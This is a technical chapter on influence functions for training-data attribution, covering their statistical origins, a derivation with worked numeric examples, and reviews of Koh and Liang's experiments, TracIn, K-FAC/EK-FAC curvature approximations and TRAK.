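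## Influence functions: the effect of one training example

Input gradients and Grad-CAM treat the trained network as fixed. For the classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, a faithful map would highlight the watermark, but it would not identify the training photographs that caused the network to use it. Influence functions are a way to search for those photographs by varying the weight of each training example.

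### Origins in robust statistics

The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4, and the median is 3. If someone mistypes the 10 as 1,000, the mean jumps to 202 and the median stays at 3. Statisticians developed influence functions to describe how strongly an estimate responds to single observations in this way. Let $T(F)$ be an estimate computed from data with distribution $F$. We mix in a small share $\epsilon$ of observations that all have the value $x$, and find the rate at which the estimate moves:

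$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\epsilon)F+\epsilon\,\delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\epsilon},$$

where $\delta_x$ is a distribution with all its weight on $x$. If the mean is $m$, the mixture has the mean $(1-\epsilon)m+\epsilon x$, so the influence of $x$ is $x-m$. For the five numbers above, the value 10 has an influence of 6 and the value 1,000 would have an influence of 996. Nothing limits what a single bad observation can do to a mean.

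Hampel (1974) treated the influence function as essentially the first derivative of an estimator and used it to study robustness. Boos and Serfling explain that he meant it to measure how much one observation contributes to the error of an estimate.

Jaeckel (1972) arrived at the same derivative from a different problem in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum. The ordinary jackknife leaves out each observation in turn and recalculates the estimate, which shows how much the estimate would vary between samples. Leaving out an observation amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Jaeckel instead gave it slightly less weight than the others and let the difference shrink to zero.

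Other statisticians used influence to inspect the data themselves. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit. Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, warned that a few cases can affect a regression so strongly that the fit reflects their peculiarities more than the overall relationship between the variables. They worked with 24 cases and 10 parameters, which Koh and Liang cite as typical of the small datasets in this literature.

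Influence functions are still used for their older purpose. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) uses a linear approximation in the data weights to assess the variability of machine-learning methods without the usual repeated refitting.

### Deriving the influence of one example

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on an example $z$ when the model has parameters $\theta$. Training on $n$ examples looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss

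$$R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta).$$

Now give one training example $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters become

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\,\big[R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)\big].$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0 .$$

This equation holds for every small $\epsilon$, which means that we can differentiate it with respect to $\epsilon$. The parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ move as $\epsilon$ changes, so both gradients change too, and the result is

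$$\big[\nabla^2R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)\big]\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0 .$$

At $\epsilon=0$, the expression in brackets is the Hessian of the average loss, $H$. Solving for the derivative gives

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Multiplying by the inverse $H^{-1}$ extends division by the curvature from one parameter to many. Koh and Liang call the formula a classic result and credit it to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). Jaeckel's memorandum already contains the single-parameter version, which divides the slope for one observation by the average curvature for all of them.

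What remains is the effect on a query $q$, the prediction whose origins we want to trace. Its loss depends on the extra weight only through the parameters, so the chain rule multiplies the two derivatives:

$$\mathcal I(z,q)=\left.\frac{dL(q,\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^T H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

A negative value means extra weight on $z$ lowers the loss at the query, so $z$ is helpful, while a positive value means $z$ is harmful. Deleting $z$ removes its weight of $1/n$, so the estimated change in the query's loss is $-\mathcal I(z,q)/n$.

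### The example's gradient and the resistance of the other data

The gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ shows how strongly the example pulls on the parameters and in which direction. Koh and Liang write out the formula for logistic regression, a linear model that predicts one of two labels, $y=1$ or $y=-1$:

$$\mathcal I(z,q)=-\,y_q\,y\;\sigma(-y_q\theta^Tx_q)\;\sigma(-y\,\theta^Tx)\;x_q^TH^{-1}x ,$$

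with $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The two factors with $\sigma$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the wrong label, for the query and for the training example. An example's pull is therefore strongest where the model is most wrong, so outliers and mislabelled examples tend to have the most influence.

The inverse Hessian measures what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training data. If many examples determine a combination of parameters, changing that combination raises their losses steeply, so one example can't change it much. An example has more influence when it pushes the parameters in a direction where the data vary little, because it meets less resistance there.

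Resistance can even turn a helpful-looking example into a harmful one. Suppose images have two pixels that are usually bright or dark together, so that, apart from a constant factor,

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a training image (1, 0.3) and a query (0.3, 1) have the same label. The training image is harmful to the query because $x_q^TH^{-1}x$ is −0.76, even though their dot product of 0.6 suggests that it should help. Training on the image raises the weight on the first pixel. To keep fitting all the images in which the two pixels match, the model has to lower the weight on the second pixel, which the query depends on most.

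Koh and Liang found this in a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every 7 would count as helpful for a query image of a 7, and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. With the Hessian, many of the harmful images were 7s. A search for the training images most similar to the query would miss these harmful 7s. Leaving out the training example's loss factor exaggerated the influence of many images that the model already fitted well.

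The derivation assumes that the parameters minimize the average loss and that this loss has second derivatives. It also assumes that the loss is strictly convex, curving upwards in every direction, so that it has only one minimum and $H$ has an inverse. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameter values meets these conditions, but a deep network usually doesn't. The result applies only when the change in the example's weight is small enough for the first derivative to predict the effect.

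### A worked example with five numbers

Deletion can violate this last condition even in a model with one parameter, $\theta$. If the training data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and the loss is $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, the average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\hat\theta=4$. The derivative of the loss on an example is $\theta-z$, which at $\hat\theta$ is −6 for the 10, and the Hessian is 1. The derivative of the mean with respect to extra weight on the 10 is therefore $-1\times(-6)=6$, which matches Hampel's definition.

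Deleting the 10 means setting $\epsilon$ to −1/5, so the influence function predicts that the mean will fall by 1.2. The mean of the remaining numbers is 2.5, so it really falls by 1.5. In this model we can write down the exact answer for any $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta=\frac{6\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}.$$

The influence function keeps the numerator and treats the denominator as 1. The denominator matters because deleting an example removes its contribution to the loss's curvature as well as its gradient, so the remaining curvature comes from four examples instead of five.

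A different step size removes this error for the mean. Breheny notes in *The Jackknife* that leaving out an observation corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/(n-1)$ when the other weights grow to keep the total at 1. With $n=5$ the step is −1/4, and the estimated change is $6\times(-1/4)=-1.5$. This estimate is exact only because the mean is linear in the weights.

The prediction is less accurate for the loss on a query. For the query 3, the deletion lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.125, a fall of 0.375. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta$ before the deletion is $4-3=1$, so the influence function predicts a fall of 1.2. That would leave a loss of −0.7, which is impossible because the loss is half a square and can't be negative.

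Most of this error comes from the query's own loss. As $\theta$ falls from 4, the loss decreases to zero at $\theta = 3$ and then rises again. The derivative at 4 doesn't reflect this later rise. Even with the correct shift of −1.5, a linear extrapolation of the loss would predict a fall of 1.5, which is an even larger error.

The same formula becomes accurate with more data. Suppose the training set contains 100 copies of each number and we delete one of the 10s. The mean falls from 4 to 3.98798, and the loss at the query changes by −0.01195. The formula gives −0.0120. Each example has a weight of 1/500, so removing one is close to an infinitesimal change.

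If we delete all 100 copies of 10, however, the mean drops to 2.5. The 100 separate estimates add up to a fall of 1.2, so we get the impossible prediction again. Deleting a large group, unlike deleting one example, is a big change even in a large dataset. Koh and Liang left the effect of whole groups, such as all the patients from one hospital, as an open question.

### Comparing predictions with retraining

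Koh and Liang checked their estimates for single examples against leave-one-out retraining. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and picked a test image that it misclassified. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects on the test image's loss, the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. Estimates that used an approximate method of applying the inverse Hessian were also accurate.

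This model met the assumptions, so the experiment mainly shows that a weight of 1/55,000 is small enough. A harder test used a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters, because it had to be retrained many times. It was trained on a tenth of the MNIST data for 500,000 steps but still had not reached a minimum, since another 500,000 steps lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12.

The formula can go wrong for such a network because the Hessian can have directions of negative curvature, in which the loss curves downward instead of upward. Damping fixes this by replacing $H$ with $H+\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda=0.01$, a direction with a curvature of −0.004 gets a curvature of 0.006, and the formula treats the parameters as if they were at a minimum of the loss. Koh and Liang used this value of $\lambda$ here.

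The other problem is that the average loss still has a slope at the stopping point, so the parameters would move even with the data unchanged. Koh and Liang considered a Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss. Near a minimum, this step is approximately a constant plus the shift the influence function predicts. The constant is the same for every training example, so it doesn't affect comparisons between examples.

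For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in the query's loss had a correlation of 0.86, which is good for a network that violated the assumptions. Images with larger predicted effects usually had larger actual effects, but the correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes were right. The retraining started from the network's existing parameters and ran for 30,000 steps, so it measured how this network would change, not what training from scratch would have produced.

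Koh and Liang next tried a loss without a second derivative at every point. A linear support vector machine, which separates two classes while trying to leave a margin between them, uses the hinge loss

$$\mathrm{Hinge}(s)=\max(0,\,1-s),$$

where $s$ is positive if the model is right and grows with its confidence. An example with $s$ below 1 pulls on the weights with constant force, and one with $s$ above 1 doesn't pull at all. At $s=0.999$, a tiny change in the weights can end the pull. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so the Hessian contains no trace of how close an example is to it. When they applied the influence formula to this loss directly, it greatly overestimated the effects of deleting examples.

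They therefore kept the trained weights and calculated influence with a smooth substitute,

$$\mathrm{SmoothHinge}(s,t)=t\ln\!\big(1+e^{(1-s)/t}\big).$$

For $t=0.001$ the two curves are nearly identical, but the substitute has a second derivative of 250 at $s=1$, so the Hessian reflects the kink. Predictions made with this substitute had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in the original hinge loss. With the much gentler curve for $t=0.1$, the correlation was 0.91. The same trick might help with ReLU networks, which have the same kind of kink. Dombrowski and colleagues used the same family of curves to smooth input gradients.

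### Two classifiers that agree about a clownfish

An accurate estimate of the effect of deleting a training example explains a prediction when it shows something about how the model learned to answer. Koh and Liang trained two very different models to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. One was the Inception v3 network with all but its last layer frozen. The other was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which compares photographs by the distance between their pixel values. They then chose a photograph of a clownfish that both models classified correctly.

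For the kernel machine, influence fell with distance in pixels, and the training photographs furthest from the query had almost no effect on the prediction. Of those nearby, the fish were mostly helpful and the dogs mostly harmful, as if the model were looking up the query's nearest neighbours. For Inception, distance in pixels mattered much less, and both dogs and fish could be helpful or harmful. For example, one of the most helpful training images for recognising the clownfish was a photograph of a dog.

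Koh and Liang looked at the two photographs that helped Inception most and concluded that it had picked up the distinctive features of clownfish, whereas the kernel machine matched images superficially. The measured relation between influence and distance is evidence for this difference, but their account of what Inception learned about clownfish is an interpretation of two pictures, since an influence score identifies a training example without showing what the model learned from it. Freezing the lower layers also made the Inception model equivalent to a logistic regression on fixed features. Influence scores could therefore measure only how the last layer used those features, and couldn't trace them back to the photographs from which Inception had originally learned them.

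### Four children in the hospital data

In another case, Koh and Liang created a fault and then used influence to trace it. They used logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with records of about 20,000 patients from more than 100 American hospitals and 127 features for each patient. The data included 24 children under the age of ten, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 of the children who had not, leaving four children, three of whom had returned. A model trained on the remaining data wrongly classified many of the children in the test data.

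The model's coefficients didn't make the cause obvious. The feature that marks a patient as a child had a large coefficient, but 14 others had larger ones. Koh and Liang then picked a random child whom the model had misclassified and calculated the influence of every training record on that prediction. The four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential record. The three who had returned were strongly harmful, and the one who had not was strongly helpful.

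This is stronger evidence of practical use than the clownfish example, because the researchers knew the true cause and the scores pointed to it without any hint about age. However, the search began with a prediction already known to be wrong. Someone who looked at the three harmful records might also conclude that they contained errors. The records were correct, and the problem was that 20 other children were missing from the training data. An influence function can rank only examples in the training data, so the user has to infer what is missing.

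### Finding mislabelled emails

Influence can also help to find bad data when nobody has a query in mind. For each example, one can ask how much its own loss would rise if it had not been in the training data. The estimate is

$$-\frac1n\,\mathcal I(z,z)=\frac1n\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^TH^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

For the five numbers, this self-influence is 7.2 for the 10, 1.8 for the 1, and at most 0.8 for the rest. The score is high when the model fits an example only because it was trained on that example, as is often the case with mislabeled examples.

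Koh and Liang tested this on a spam filter, a logistic regression trained on the words in 4,147 emails. They reversed the labels of a random 10% and simulated a person checking emails and correcting wrong labels. Checking in order of self-influence found the reversed labels sooner and took fewer checks to restore accuracy on 1,035 test emails than checking at random or starting with the highest training loss. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different reversed labels.

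The score improves on training loss because it also accounts for the size of the example's pull and the resistance it meets. An email with an unusual combination of words may have a moderate loss because the model has adapted to it, and few other emails resist that adaptation. However, the score doesn't distinguish a wrong label from a rare but correct example. In the list of five numbers, the 10 would score 7.2 whether it was a typing error or a correct measurement.

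### Which features of a training example matter

Knowing that four children caused an error still leaves open which facts about them mattered. To find out, we can change a training example instead of its weight. Koh and Liang replace $z=(x,y)$ with $z_\delta=(x+\delta,y)$ by moving weight from the old version to the new one. Each version affects the parameters according to the formula above, so moving the full weight of $1/n$ shifts them by approximately

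$$-\frac1n H^{-1}\big[\nabla_\theta L(z_\delta,\hat\theta)-\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big].$$

The change $\delta$ can be large here, because the approximation only requires the change in weight to be small. The formula can therefore be used for a changed word or label, which can't be changed by an infinitesimal amount. In the list of five numbers, the formula predicts a shift of −1 when the 10 is replaced with a 5, which is exactly right.

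For a small change in continuous features, we can go one step further and replace the difference between the two gradients with a derivative. The effect on the query's loss is then approximately

$$-\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta L(q,\hat\theta)^T\,H^{-1}\,\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta .$$

The mixed derivative $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$ is a matrix with one entry for each pair of parameter and feature. Each entry is the rate at which the derivative of the training example's loss with respect to that parameter changes as the feature increases. Multiplying the matrix by the other two factors gives one number per feature, which estimates how the query's loss would change if that feature were slightly higher in the training example.

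The formula combines input gradients and influence functions by differentiating an influence score with respect to the features of a training example. If the training example is an image, the result is a saliency map over its pixels.

Changing a data point's value can have a quite different effect from changing its weight, as Jaeckel noted when he differentiated by weight. The number 4 in the list equals the mean, so giving it extra weight doesn't change the mean. But raising its value by 1 raises the mean by 0.2, as it would for any of the other four numbers. A prediction may therefore depend on a training example's features even if the example has no influence when influence is measured by weight.

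Koh and Liang applied the mixed derivative to the four children and found that the feature marking them as children contributed strongly to their influence. They also used it to make invisible changes to training images of dogs and fish. They attacked each of 591 test images separately by changing a single training image, and reversed the prediction for 335 of them.

### Maps on training photographs

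In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) developed such maps into a method of explanation. Their systematic application to images is new. Koh and Liang had already mentioned using pixel-wise influence for explanation in the 2017 paper, and the hospital case relies on it, although Bacha and George write that this potential went unrecognised there.

Bacha and George begin with a model in which they can calculate everything exactly. The correct rule is $y=x_1+x_2$. All training examples have $x_2=0$ except one, which lies at $(0,c)$, and the model is a linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. For a query at $(0,t)$, the prediction is

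$$\frac{t\,c^2}{c^2+\lambda},$$

and all of it comes from the second feature of that single example. With $c=2$, $\lambda=1$ and $t=1$, the prediction is 0.8. A list of influential examples would name the right example, and the finer calculation also names the right feature.

For deep networks, they replaced the influence function with the cosine of the angle between the two loss gradients,

$$S(z,q)=\frac{\nabla_\theta L(q,\hat\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)}{\|\nabla_\theta L(q,\hat\theta)\|\,\|\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\|},$$

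and differentiated this with respect to the pixels of the training image. The cosine needs no Hessian. Its sign is the reverse of the influence score's, so helpful examples have positive values.

Bacha and George relate the cosine to the influence function through damping. For two directions with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the inverse of the damped Hessian is 91 times as large in the flat direction as in the steep one when $\lambda=0.01$, but only 1% larger when $\lambda=1000$. With the larger $\lambda$, the inverse scales both directions almost equally, so the curvature from the other data has almost no effect on the relative influence of examples. Dividing by the length of each gradient then gives the cosine and removes the advantage of examples with a high loss.

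They chose the cosine partly because it takes little compute and partly because influence functions disappointed them. For one test image, the cosine returned training images that looked like it, while influence functions returned atypical images with a high loss. This is a reason to find the cosine more plausible, but not evidence that the cosine is more faithful, since the atypical images may be the ones that changed the model most. In the logistic regression on ones and sevens, dropping the Hessian gave the wrong sign for the influence of many training images.

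The maps did vary sensibly with the query. For a training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the query showed a person and the dog when the query showed a dog. In another case, a network had labelled a sheep as a dog. The two most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian and one of a dog and a sheep, and the map highlighted the dog in the second image.

In the most instructive experiment, Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows and planted a shortcut, a red square in the corner of the training photographs of sheep. The test photographs had no squares, and the network often labelled the sheep in them as cows. Grad-CAM, applied to one of these mistakes, mainly highlighted the sheep. The cause was the missing red square, which Grad-CAM could not highlight because it was not in the photograph. The most influential training images showed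 sheep with red squares, and their maps highlighted the squares.

Bacha and George also varied how common the shortcut was. They added a patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog images in a small training set of dogs, ships and cars. As the share rose, the network more often classified ships with a patch as dogs, and more of each map's brightest 10% lay inside the patch. The maps therefore followed a change in the network's behaviour that the researchers could measure separately.

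To test the maps on ordinary images, they trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and set aside a tenth of the training data. For each of 50 queries, they found the 20 most helpful images among those set aside. They kept only some of the pixels in each image, filled the rest with the average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. Training on the pixels that a good map picks out should lower the query's loss the most.

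| Pixels kept | Change in loss, highest-ranked pixels | Change in loss, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

Keeping the highest-ranked pixels helped more than keeping random ones, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60%. But the benefit did not steadily increase as more of them were kept. The top 10% lowered the loss about twice as much as the top 20%, perhaps because half-blank images are as unfamiliar to a network in training as they are in a deletion test. The test also matches the cosine closely, because both concern one small training step. The experiment does not show whether the same pixels would matter if they were removed from the training data and the network were retrained from the start.

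## Computing influence in large networks

Koh and Liang checked influence estimates against retraining on a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters. Its Hessian has 7,840² entries, or about 61 million, which take up 246 megabytes at four bytes each. A network with 10 million parameters is small by current standards, but its Hessian has 100 trillion entries and would fill 400 terabytes. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so inverting this Hessian directly would take around $10^{21}$ operations.

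The influence formula also requires the gradient of the loss on every training example. Computing one gradient takes about as much computation as training on that example once, so scoring a whole training set takes about as much as one training pass over it.

### Solving without writing down the Hessian

The influence of a training example $z$ on a query $q$ is $-\nabla L(q)^TH^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Koh and Liang multiply from the left, first computing

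$$s_q=H^{-1}\nabla L(q)$$

and then $-s_q\cdot\nabla L(z)$ for each training example. The vector $s_q$ has one entry per parameter and doesn't depend on $z$, so one solve per query is enough. Starting from the right would take 55,000 solves for 55,000 training images.

Finding $s_q$ requires only products of the Hessian with a vector. Such a product is the rate at which the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$:

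$$Hv=\left.\frac{d}{dt}\nabla R(\theta+tv)\right|_{t=0}.$$

Automatic differentiation computes it for one example in about the time of an ordinary gradient, without forming the matrix.

Koh and Liang describe two ways to compute $H^{-1}v$ from these products. The first, conjugate gradients, minimises $\tfrac12t^THt-v^Tt$ over $t$. The gradient of this expression is $Ht-v$, so the minimum is at $t=H^{-1}v$. An exact solution takes as many iterations as there are parameters, but far fewer often give a good approximation. Each iteration goes through the whole training set.

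The other method, known as LiSSA, uses the series $H^{-1}=I+(I-H)+(I-H)^2+\dots$, which converges if the loss is scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1. It starts with $r_0=v$ and repeats

$$r_j=v+(I-\tilde H_j)\,r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde H_j$ is the Hessian for one randomly chosen training example. With a single parameter, a constant curvature of 0.5 and $v=1$, the results are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the right answer of 2. If the curvature is 0.01, the right answer is 100, but after 100 steps the series has reached only 64. Convergence is therefore slowest in flat directions, where the other training data offer the least resistance and influence can be greatest.

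For the logistic regression on MNIST, Koh and Liang averaged ten repeats of 5,000 steps, which took 50,000 single-example products, fewer than the number of training images. A single repeat was noisier but still found the most influential images. LiSSA is harder to use on deep networks. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out that it often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and that every new query needs a new solve.

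### Measuring agreement with retraining

Cheaper methods give up some of this calculation, so researchers need a way to tell how much accuracy they lose. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which tests predictions about groups of training examples:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, each containing, for example, half of it.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output, such as the loss at the query.
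3. For each subset, add up the scores that the method gave to the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded outputs, and average it over many queries.

Suppose four training examples have influence scores of −3, −1, 0 and 2. The scores add up to −4 for the first and second examples, −1 for the first and fourth, and 2 for the third and fourth, so the loss should rise in that order. If training on each pair separately gives losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 respectively, the last two are in the wrong order and the rank correlation is 0.5.

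Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough to estimate the LDS. The LDS checks only the order of the effects, not their size. It is also a hard test for a derivative, because leaving out half the data is a large change and adding up scores assumes that examples don't interact.

Another approach, datamodels, uses regression to fit the scores directly to the outputs of retrained models. Park and colleagues treat it as a kind of oracle because it predicts the results of retraining so well, but it may require tens or even hundreds of thousands of models.

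### Gradient products without curvature

The simplest approximation replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and compares the gradients of the query and the training example, as Bacha and George did with their cosine. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) justifies gradient products without relying on influence functions. When training takes a step of size $\eta$ on example $z$, the parameters move by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, so the loss at the query falls by about $\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$. The paper's method, TracIn, adds up these amounts over the steps that used $z$.

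If each step uses one example and we record the exact change in the query's loss, the training examples' scores add up to the total fall in that loss during training. Integrated Gradients has the same property for features, and Sundararajan helped design both methods.

Recording every step is impractical, so TracIn uses $k$ saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_i).$$

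This requires computing $k$ gradients per training example and storing $k$ copies of the model, but not inverting a matrix. Here a positive score means the example is helpful, which is the opposite of the sign convention in the influence formula.

An example's TracIn score depends on when training used it. Suppose the earlier model, which estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, starts training from $\theta=0$ with a step size of 0.1. A step on the 10 moves $\theta$ to 1 and lowers the loss at the query 3 by 2.5, compared with a TracIn estimate of 3. At the end of training, where $\theta=4$, another step on the 10 would move the model further from the query, so its estimate is −0.6. The 10 is harmful according to an influence function, which uses only the final $\theta$, while a TracIn score also includes the 10's early benefit.

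On an MNIST network with 240,000 parameters, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between TracIn's estimates of the changes in loss at individual training steps and the actual changes. This shows that TracIn follows the original run closely, but not what would happen in a run without a given training example.

They also changed the labels of 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. Both methods used only the last layer. Early checkpoints exposed more mislabelled deer and frogs, and later ones exposed more mislabelled trucks. Finding wrong labels is useful, but it doesn't test whether the method can trace a particular query back to training examples. On the LDS, Park and colleagues found TracIn much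 less predictive than their own method.

Pruthi and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is the wrong standard when the data contain duplicates. Deleting one of two identical photographs may leave the prediction unchanged even if the model learned it from the pair, whereas TracIn assigns influence to both.

### Curvature one layer at a time

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, keeps an estimate of the Hessian but makes it small enough to invert. It does this by using the structure of the gradients in a fully connected layer. Let $a$ be the list of $M$ numbers that enter the layer and $s$ the list of $P$ derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's sums. The gradient for the weights is the matrix $sa^T$, so in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the gradient's million entries depend on only 2,000 numbers.

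K-FAC makes three approximations:

1. It replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear functions of the parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the usual losses, this matrix has no directions of negative curvature.
2. It sets every entry that links two different layers to zero, leaving one block per layer.
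3. It assumes that $a$ and $s$ are statistically independent. Each block is then the Kronecker product $A\otimes S$ of two small matrices, where $A$ is the average of $aa^T$ and $S$ the average of $ss^T$.

Inverting $A$ and $S$ separately is enough to invert the block. If $V$ is the query's gradient for the layer, written as a matrix, the layer's part of $s_q$ is $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. For the layer with a million weights, this means inverting two matrices of width 1,000, which takes about $2\times10^9$ operations instead of $10^{18}$.

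The independence assumption can make the curvature estimate too large or too small. Suppose a weight's input $a$ and error signal $s$ are both 1 on the same half of the examples and 0 on the rest. The curvature is the average of $(as)^2$, which is 0.5. K-FAC multiplies the averages of $a^2$ and $s^2$ and gets 0.25, which doubles the influence that passes through this weight. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, keeps the directions K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one from the gradients. This requires one more number for each weight.

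| Layer | Weights | Entries in the full block | Entries in K-FAC's matrices | Numbers stored for EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs | 1 million | 1 trillion | 2 million | 3 million |
| 1,000 inputs, 4,000 outputs | 4 million | 16 trillion | 17 million | 21 million |

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. They measured accuracy against a modified training problem that keeps the model close to its current state, because retraining such models was infeasible. They also held the attention layers fixed and calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptrons, the other main type of layer in a transformer. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this shortcut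 on a language model with about 1.6 million parameters in these two kinds of layer. Leaving out attention lowered the accuracy of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523.

Once the solve takes little compute, calculating the training gradients takes the largest share. Grosse and colleagues note that searching all the text used to train a large language model would cost millions of dollars, as much as the training itself, and each new query would require another search. One remedy is to calculate gradients only for the 10,000 passages that share the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses passages that influenced the model and are worded differently from the query.

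They therefore also processed many queries together, computing each training gradient once and multiplying it by every query's $s_q$. Each $s_q$ is as large as the part of the model under study, so they compressed it layer by layer into matrices of rank 32. For the layer with a million weights, this stores 64,000 numbers instead of a million. The compression changed the influence scores very little and let them keep hundreds of queries in memory.

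### Whether better curvature gives better scores

A more accurate Hessian does not necessarily give more accurate attributions, because the influence formula itself only approximates retraining. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Better Hessians Matter*, using networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 8-by-8-pixel images of digits. To measure the LDS, they retrained 5,000 networks for each setting, using 50 random seeds for each of 100 subsets.

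The exact Hessian generally gave the best scores, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, a version of that matrix that treats each layer separately, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The error of an approximate inverse was measured by applying it to a gradient, multiplying the result by the exact Hessian and checking how far the product was from the original gradient. The table shows how much each approximation contributed to the total error and to the total drop in LDS in a network with eight layers.

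| Approximation | Share of error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton matrix | 4% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
| Separate layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| EK-FAC's directions | 30% | −2% (a slight gain) | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC's curvatures | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. After ten epochs, using the Gauss-Newton matrix added little error but caused most of the drop in the scores. After 1,000 epochs, it had almost no effect on the scores, and most of the drop came from treating the layers separately and from K-FAC's rough curvatures. The size of an error in the matrix therefore does not reliably predict its effect on attribution. Deeper networks had lower LDS values with every method, and the differences between methods narrowed as training approached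 convergence.

These networks were tiny, and Hong and colleagues warn that the ranking of the methods may not hold for large ones. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used K-FAC on GPT-2-type language models and found that the eigenvalue correction didn't clearly improve attribution. They applied it to compressed gradients, and the compression may have removed some of the detail that the correction is meant to preserve.

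### Compressed gradients

Another way to make the matrix smaller is to compress the gradients first. We multiply each gradient by the same suitably scaled random matrix with $k$ rows, which gives a list of $k$ numbers. The dot product of two of these lists is close to the dot product of the original gradients. For unrelated gradients of length 1, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt k$, or 0.03 when $k$ is 1,000, however many parameters the network has.

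Park and colleagues built TRAK on such projections. For a classifier with two classes, it works as follows:

1. Treat the network's logit as a linear function of its parameters, so that an example's gradient takes the place of its features.
2. Project every gradient to $k$ numbers, written $\phi$.
3. Apply a standard leave-one-out approximation for logistic regression to these new features. In simplified form, the score of $z$ is $\phi_q^T(\Phi^T\Phi)^{-1}\phi_z\,(1-p_z)$, where $\Phi$ contains the projected gradients of all training examples and $p_z$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label of $z$.
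4. Repeat this for several independently trained networks and average the results.

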